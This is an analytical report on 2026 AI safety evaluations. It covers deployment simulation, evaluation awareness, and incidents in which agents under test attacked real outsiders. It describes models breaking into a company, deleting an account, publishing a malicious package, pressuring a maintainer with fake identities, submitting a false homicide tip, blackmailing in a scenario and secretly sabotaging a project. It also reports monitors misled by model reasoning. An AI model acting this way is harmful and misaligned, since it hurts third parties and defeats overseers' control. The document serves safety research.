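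One large advantage of real conversations over invented scenarios is that models rarely mistake them for tests. The June version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations, labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and 99 to 100 per cent of runs from conventional tests.

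GPT-5.2 also mentioned being tested slightly less often in the simulation than in real use. A reply in the comments under *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to bring up testing when a tool throws an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and a simulation of ordinary chat may contain fewer such surprises. If so, their absence is also a flaw in the simulation, since the OpenAI team observes that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

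### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat. A single Codex run can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, servers and accounts. Rebuilding all of those systems as they were at the time is impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to the live ones is too risky. The OpenAI team therefore had a language model write the tools' replies, and gave it four kinds of help:

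- the original run, so that an identical call could receive an identical reply, including any error;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The team tested this on roughly 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. A judge model, GPT-5.4, saw the start of a run and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each kind of help improved the result on its own. The team had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator's and the judge's prompts in turn, so the final judge was not easy to fool.

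### Why looking real is not enough

OpenAI's experiment shows that two sets of runs can look alike to a judge and still differ in behaviour. The judge couldn't distinguish real continuations from GPT-5.4 from simulated ones by GPT-5.5, yet OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned in most categories when it ran both models in simulation. A judge that misses a difference between two models could also miss a change that the simulator causes in one model's behaviour.

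Misbehaviour is also rare, and we can learn little about rare cases from a judge's average. Suppose the simulator is perfect in 99 runs out of 100 and obviously fake in the other one. The judge guesses in the 99 and is always right in the one, so it picks the simulated run as the real one with probability $0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.495$, which is the result the team obtained. The one bad run could well be the run in which the agent tries to access a password or a production server, since these often lie outside the code that the simulator can run.

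Even a perfect judge would leave a lot of room. If such a judge identifies the real run with probability $a$, and the same model produced both runs, the real and simulated rates of any behaviour satisfy

$$|r_{\text{sim}} - r_{\text{real}}| \le 2a - 1.$$

With $a = 0.505$, the two rates can differ by up to one percentage point, or 1,000 cases per 100,000. The highest real rate in the table of ChatGPT forecasts is 322 per 100,000.

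Another problem is that the judge compares two finished transcripts, while the tested model receives one reply at a time and decides what to do next. If the disk-cleaning agent tries to delete a protected folder, "deleted" and "permission denied" are both believable replies, so a judge has no reason to object to either. But only "permission denied" gives the agent a reason to look for a way around the restriction. If the simulator returns "deleted" where the real server would have refused, the evaluator never finds out how the agent would have responded to the refusal.

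A better test is to run the same model in both settings and compare how often it misbehaves. The team did this with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI reports that the simulated and real rates matched "just about, within error bars". This supports the tool simulator more directly than the 49.5 per cent figure does, although wide error bars would hide a sizeable difference in the rarest categories.

OpenAI has since used the tool simulator for a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret key in a running service's settings and used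 the key to read Slack messages. Such a run can only occur if the simulated environment contains a key, so a simulation without such keys would have produced a lower count from the same model.

The judge in this study picked the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the judge's result more informative, because the original traffic came from a mix of models and Astra may mention testing more than they do. That is a fair objection to comparing 9.6 with 0.76, but the judge's result isn't a good substitute, because the judge was a different model and what matters is whether Astra can tell it is being tested. The comparison between Astra and Sol seems more reliable than the absolute rates. When OpenAI excluded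 every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

### Simulated and real shops

Small businesses run by AI agents offer a looser comparison. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents over long periods, built Vending-Bench, in which a language model manages a simulated vending machine. Anthropic describes a real shop as a logical next step. Willison's *Project Vend* recounts how the two companies put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, named the model Claudius and told it to make a profit. Claudius could take notes, search the web and talk to its customers over Slack.

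In the simulation, some models did well on average. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Vending-Bench and Project Vend*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with more than a human did at the same task. But every model's results varied widely between runs, and some runs failed after the agent misread the state of its business. In one, a Claude model decided that the machine's $2 daily fee was a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI.

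The real shop lost money. Anthropic reports that employees persuaded Claudius to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

In both the simulation and the office, an agent that had been running for a long time came to believe something absurd about its situation and acted on it. The good financial results in the simulation did not carry over to the office. This is weak evidence that the simulation was too easy, because the models were different versions and beating one person in a simulation is not the same as making a profit in an office.

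The losses on tungsten cubes are more instructive because they happened when real customers found it funny to talk the shopkeeper into bad deals. A simulated customer will do that only if a designer anticipates it. The simulation's designers seem to have drawn a similar lesson. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version that builds on experience from real deployments and adds suppliers who act against the agent's interests.

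Andon Labs has since moved on to real cafés, stores and radio stations. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) explains how the company can turn these businesses' operating histories into repeatable tests. This resembles deployment simulation because the histories contain real customers' requests. But like any log, they contain no reply to a new agent that acts differently, for example by refusing a customer's first request for a discount.

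## How did tests meant to be contained reach real systems in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against people or organisations outside the test. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that was open by mistake, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

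### Anthropic's first three incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and it disclosed them publicly on 30 July.

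In all three cases, Claude was working on a capture-the-flag task in an environment built by Irregular. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines they both thought were sandboxed were online. The parser and executor did not cause this fault, since a call to a third party's server has the same form as any other call.

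"You have no internet access" also describes the environment rather than forbidding internet use, and it gave Claude a reason to think that any internet it found was fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks evaluators to write an instruction instead. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had made the scope clear.

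Most of the tasks had further faults of their own. The table includes a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

| Model | Further circumstance | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Broke into the company's web application, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The model lost access |
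| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the task mentioned a software package that nobody had registered on the real public repository | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
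| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The abort command didn't work | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |

In three of the four incidents, the model turned to real systems after failing to reach or solve its intended target. The 24-hour limit on targets was an avoidable cause. The runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a target can disappear while the agent is still working, leaving it with an instruction to find a flag but no legitimate place to look.

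### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

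AISI doesn't call this a sandbox escape, because no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's infrastructure but did little to protect anyone else.

The harness's prompts also contributed. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. But the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the information it needed to solve the task as intended.

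Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), compared with 1 of 35 (3 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic suspects something similar in the Opus 4.7 runs, where the model found accounts, probably created by other AI agents, on the real company's site. An evaluator can rebuild a sandbox before every run, but on the live internet one run can change the environment for the next. When that happens, a count of affected runs overstates how often the behaviour arose independently.

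AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. The team caught them through general system monitoring, since the evaluation had no monitor of its own. By contrast, Anthropic's incident with the early Opus 4.6 went unnoticed from January until August. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs had finished.

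### The abort command that failed

The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer complete the task and used a command to abort. Anthropic says the command failed because its evaluation harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

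The agent's requests to stop were attempted actions that the harness never executed. An evaluator who counted only executed actions would see the break-in but not the attempts to stop. Unlike a parser that loses harmful calls, this fault made the agent look worse than it was.

The failed command explains why the run continued, but not why the model broke into a stranger's machine. The model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1 per cent of passages, and never raised the question of whether anyone had authorised the attack. Anthropic is still less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because of the model's attempts to stop.

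The incident came to light by chance, when staff collecting transcripts for METR noticed that Anthropic's July search had missed a set that also had internet access. That search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity.

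That result is less conclusive than the number of transcripts suggests. What matters is how often the search detects an incident when there is one, and only four known cases test this. If each had the same independent chance of detection, finding all four is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a detection rate as low as

$$0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47.$$

A model's written reasoning can also mislead the model reviewing it. A different Claude-based monitor that Anthropic ran on the Mythos 5 transcript flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

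### Harness failure or model failure?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By 31 August, it was describing a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems, and said the evaluation set-up had contributed. In September, it named the two problems as biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also withdrew its July explanation that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It had based that explanation on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

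OpenAI changed its view in the same direction. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw its incident mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

There is a good case for blaming the harness. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The models had the task of breaking into something, with a false description of their situation and no stated limits. Realistic details were weak evidence that a system was real, because designers deliberately put such details into cyber ranges. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the harness even after the September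 assessment, and stresses that no model had decided to break out.

The failed exit also supports this view. When Anthropic re-ran the internal research model with a working way to abandon the task, it always quit soon after discovering that its target was down. OpenAI's models may have faced a similar problem, since the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit".

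How long could a false prompt excuse a false belief? Suppose Claude begins 99 per cent sure that it has no access to the real internet, and each sign it meets is three times as likely on the real internet as in a replica. (Both numbers are invented.) After $n$ independent signs, the odds that the internet is real are

$$\frac{3^n}{99}.$$

The probability is about 8 per cent after two signs, 71 per cent after five and 99.8 per cent after ten. So Claude could reasonably dismiss the first few signs, but not a long series of them, and Mythos 5's run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. In practice, the signs aren't independent, and a good enough replica would produce all of them. But then no evidence could count against the idea that the environment is a replica. It is also hard to believe that anyone would build working email providers, payment services and a public software repository for one exercise.

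Mythos 5's own reasoning is stronger evidence against the harness explanation than this calculation. Early on, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, but never tested that conclusion systematically. It then looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which few exercises would require.

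One of Anthropic's comparisons is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result on its own, they classed 79 per cent as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. But the copies hadn't read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. Anyone told this should be slower to conclude that a system is real, so the prompt explains some of the gap, though the comparison can't show how much.

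In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model recognised that its target was a real company, so the incident didn't result from mistaking a real target for a simulated one. The model assumed the company was part of the exercise because the site was reachable and had the right name. The missing scope and the shared name made that mistake easier, but the model almost never questioned whether it had permission, even while downloading real users' data.

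AISI's incident is the best reason to look beyond Anthropic's particular faults. In that incident the open connection was deliberate, and AISI doesn't list a false statement about the network among the causes, but Mythos 5 still acted against outsiders. So its behaviour in Irregular's environment can't have been only a response to the false statement it was given there.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Sealing the environment would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents whatever the model was like, so the harness fault explains how the attacks reached real systems. It doesn't show that the models behaved well. To judge that, we can compare them with a careful agent given the same prompt and results. Such an agent might have scanned a few real machines before it understood what they were, but it would not have deleted an account at a company it knew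 to be real, or kept trying for hours to publish malware after noticing that the attack might be real. The September account therefore seems closer to the truth for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, while the early Opus 4.6's behavior is the easiest to excuse.

The internal research model is harder to judge. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it wasn't, but it stopped when it recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models respond better. Anthropic has since become more cautious about that interpretation, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from the same point.

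Anthropic's change of mind is more credible because it goes against the company's interest, but both accounts come from the company that trained the models. Its staff sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. METR will have access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident. METR published its report on the OpenAI incident on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own findings.

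### The October disclosure

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed milder cases, from both evaluations and its staff's own use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
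- getting around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier incidents.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, which had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip it submitted, in which the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter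 personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

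In this case, Anthropic had deliberately connected a model to random pages on the live web and asked it to do things there, so some contact with strangers was likely. A copy of the page with a scripted form would have recorded the same words without sending them to the police. The model was still partly at fault, because trying out a web page doesn't require inventing a witness to a killing, and a false tip could reasonably count as destructive.

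Anthropic calls most of the October cases "persistence", its term for working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task can't be completed as given. The tip doesn't obviously fit, since no rule blocked the model. The term better suits the cases involving the paid data and the page-fetching tool.

The October cases also weaken Anthropic's September reassurance that the behaviour in its four incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean developers' forum's summary of the new report, points out that the cases the report describes in detail arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of targets, permitted actions and network limits could have prevented some of them. But it accepts that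 users give models ambiguous tasks every day, and better evaluation prompts would not change that.

Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches cases like these.

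## Does a model act differently when it believes nothing is real?

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack, and then decided that the internet was simulated. Such beliefs could distort an evaluation in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects its conduct is being tested and wants to pass, or worse if it thinks its targets are fake and nobody can get hurt.

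*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack on the open-source maintainer during AISI's tests. It distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, from simulation awareness, its belief that nothing in its environment is real. Evaluation awareness can make a test understate how often a model would misbehave in deployment, while simulation awareness can make the test overstate it. A model can have one without the other. The Claude models in the 2026 incidents knew they were in a hacking exercise, but this gave them no reason to hold back because such exercises reward breaking in.

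### Better behaviour in a suspected test

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures evaluation awareness in two ways. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or output. Prompted awareness is how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. The two can differ widely. In simulated hacking challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs, but identified one 45 per cent of the time when asked what the exercise was for.

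The best-known evidence that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested comes from the 2025 blackmail experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement. In one version, the system prompt told the model to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before doing anything else.

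Opus 4 said it was in a real deployment in 21.4 per cent of 500 runs, said it was in an evaluation in 64.8 per cent, and gave no verdict in 13.8 per cent. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real and in 6.5 per cent of those it called an evaluation.

This is a correlation, because the model judged for itself in each run whether it was being evaluated. Reasoning at length about how contrived the emails were might have led it both to conclude that it was being evaluated and to decide against blackmailing the executive. Or, in runs where it was already heading towards blackmail, it might have been less likely to question the set-up.

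The notice in the system prompt is closer to an experiment, since Anthropic decided which runs received it. Without the notice, Opus 4 blackmailed in 86 per cent of runs when it faced only the threat of replacement, and in 96 per cent when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the rate must have been between 16 and 30 per cent, depending on how often the model blackmailed in the runs where it gave no verdict on whether the scenario was real. Even in the runs that the model called real, the rate was below 86 per cent, which suggests that the extra deliberation had some effect whatever the model concluded.

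Researchers can also manipulate awareness from inside the model. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) does this with activation steering on GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model. If $h$ is the model's internal state at some layer and $v$ is a direction associated with a trait, steering replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Directions associated with sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as directions associated with scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals. Fine-tuning a model to be more sycophantic raised it too. These experiments show what can cause awareness, not what awareness does to behaviour. But they count against the assumption that a model which notices a test must be hiding something. It may be looking for what the tester wants.

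*SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24 per cent of hazardous-task episodes were unsafe when the model's reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39 per cent otherwise. The other two open-weight models showed the same pattern. But a model that tries to please its testers may guess wrongly what they want. In one episode, a model wrote in its reasoning that the right answer might be to refuse, then added, "But the eval probably wants the pour done," and the robot poured.

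Suspicion doesn't always go with better behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models work on a fictional research project they had earlier objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the other 8. The difference between 58 and 50 per cent is too small to be meaningful with so few runs, but there is no sign of the large drop seen in the blackmail experiment.

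The effect matters more as models get better at recognising tests. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge with access to readouts of the model's internals scored transcripts on whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell which way to correct the audit's results.

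### Worse behaviour towards targets that seem fake

Anthropic's September assessment studies the opposite effect mainly by resampling, or re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the model's input. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model wrote the tool results, so no action reached a real system.

During its run, Mythos 5 almost never called its tool outputs real, although copies of it that saw each output on its own usually did. It described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of its actions, and in 27 per cent it didn't say whether they were real. If a mistaken belief was driving the attack, better evidence should have stopped it.

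Anthropic resampled from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. Anthropic edited the preceding tool output or inserted a new one, adding signs that the system was real or that it was fake, such as different certificate details. The model then continued for five turns.

At action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of runs without signs of reality and 88 per cent with them. Yet it acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of runs, whichever version of the evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in 74 to 89 per cent of runs, and the evidence had no significant effect. In one re-run, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

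Then Anthropic added a line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model did not go on to publish the package by the original route in any run, although in 22 per cent of runs it searched for a simulated way to publish it. Mythos 5 therefore stopped when it was certain that its targets were real, but not when it thought they might be. Continuing despite that possibility was reckless, even if every doubt it expressed was sincere.

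Järviniemi and colleagues found a case in which even plain statements failed. They took the summary the scaffold wrote when it compacted Mythos 5's context, just before the model submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project. To this they added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live internet, that real people would suffer the consequences, and that the maintainer was not an authorised target. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it direct questions.

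With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

The method may explain some of this. The edited summary included a warning that the attack would hurt real people but still listed the attack among the model's next steps, and the team counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. Even so, a careful agent with such contradictory notes should at least stop and ask.

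The position of the information probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Anthropic's decisive line was in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan. AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary of an attack already under way. Another Anthropic experiment, which inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope, supports this explanation. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since then, and 40 per cent when it had taken three.

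The internal research model provides the most direct manipulation of belief. Anthropic resampled it from the moment when it had recognised a real company and called off its attack. Without any edits, it backed down within ten turns in only 5.5 per cent of re-runs. Anthropic then wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning for it:

| Opening supplied to the model | Re-runs in which it backed down |
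|---|---|
| The environment is real | 100% |
| Neutral text | 14% |
| The environment is simulated | 0% |

Supplying any opening seems to have raised the rate somewhat, so the comparison with neutral text matters. Even so, the rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, which shows that what the model had just written about its situation could decide what it did. The result doesn't show that the model would have reached the right belief unaided. When Anthropic replayed the stretch in which the model had investigated the internet, the model wrongly concluded in 75 per cent of replays that the internet was simulated.

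### When permission matters and reality doesn't

Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised its target as a real company, so a belief that it was in a simulation could not excuse what it did. Anthropic resampled the run with some additions that made the company look more real and others that made it clearer that the model had no permission.

| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Any action against the company |
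|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The domain record made no difference, but this doesn't show that Opus 4.7 would attack real and fake targets equally often, because the model already believed the company was real. When Anthropic asked it during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89 per cent of the time.

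The model's mistaken belief was that it had permission. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75 per cent of samples. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, and the model acknowledged every time that it did not. Asked what the target was, it gave an average probability of 47 per cent to a real company working with the exercise's organisers and 25 per cent to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

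An evaluator who varied only the signs that the environment was real would have concluded that nothing in it could restrain Opus 4.7, while one who varied only permission would have found the model much more responsive. The 23 per cent includes visits to public pages, so the banner was more effective against damaging actions than the total suggests.

### Rebuilding the incidents in simulation

Resampling starts in the middle of a run, after the model has already misbehaved, and the model may continue to misbehave because its context is full of bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore also built new capture-the-flag scenarios with a simulated internet and no solution within the stated scope. A language model acting as an auditor ran each scenario and simulated the tools and people in it. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity,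 planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 scenarios. They used a narrower measure, the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
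| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Both tests put Mythos 5 far ahead of the others, and this is the most reliable result. The absolute rates are much less secure. Opus 5 is either a model that does serious harm in nearly a third of such tasks or one that almost never completes an attack. The definitions explain part of the gap. In AISI's test, for example, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 per cent of runs, which would count as severe harm by Anthropic's definition. (Opus 4.8 also ran out of context in about three quarters of AISI's runs, so a longer test might have raised its rates.)

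Anthropic warns that its rates are probably too high because the auditor was trying to bring out misbehaviour, whereas an ordinary environment doesn't adapt to a model's weaknesses. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear permission arise in real use.

Whenever a model did severe harm in Anthropic's scenarios, its reasoning treated something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they called the environment a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to act harmfully after reaching it.

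All of these models were right, because the environment was a simulation. A model that notices that an automated auditor's messages read like a language model's has good reason to infer this. Hacking exercises also involve attacking simulated machines by design. But AISI's scenarios stated which target was in scope, so attacking anyone else broke that instruction even if the victim wasn't real. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of all runs. Those attempts are good evidence that it will exceed its instructions in a simulation, but much weaker evidence that it would attack a real person.

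The same test may instead understate the danger of the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that these models suspected an alignment evaluation far more often than Mythos 5 did. The models' low rates may reflect better values, better detection of tests, or both, and AISI does not claim to know which. A single simulated scenario can therefore overstate one model's danger and understate another's.

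Anthropic tried two other kinds of scenario. In one, models got coding tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model on these tasks, but its chart puts the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70 per cent. So the tendency to cross boundaries isn't limited to hacking exercises or to Mythos 5.

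The last scenario was a simplified version of the attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face. None of eight production Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in training tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. The prompt told every model that it was in a cyber evaluation, so knowing this evidently isn't enough to make a model willing to attack anything within reach.

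### What a stated belief can prove

Nearly all of these findings depend on what models write about their beliefs, and Mythos 5's statements changed with how Anthropic asked. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question and in 27 per cent when the question was described as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission and claimed certainty in 56 per cent of cases, and stopped or reduced its actions in 7 per cent. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of one belief.

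The scaffold also affected the answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact about 88 per cent of the time. That rate fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and almost to zero after the scaffold first compacted the context, then jumped to about 40 per cent after the second compaction. Each compaction gave the model a different summary to work from but did not change whether the internet was real.

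Järviniemi and colleagues found a likely route for such changes. The original summary from AISI's run referred to the people Mythos 5 was targeting as "personas". A guess from earlier in the run had become part of the description of the task, and the model could no longer see how little evidence there had been for it. (The team replaced this wording before running its own experiments.)

AISI's researchers also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files. It gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, and all of them favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. This supports AISI's view that Mythos 5 was reasoning towards a convenient conclusion. But the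 one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people tend to notice bad arguments more easily when they know the conclusion is false.

Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into written explanations. Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. In 44 of these, or 19 per cent, the tool's output carried a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic describes this result as inconclusive on its own. The model may have had doubts it didn't express, but the tool's explanations can also be made up.

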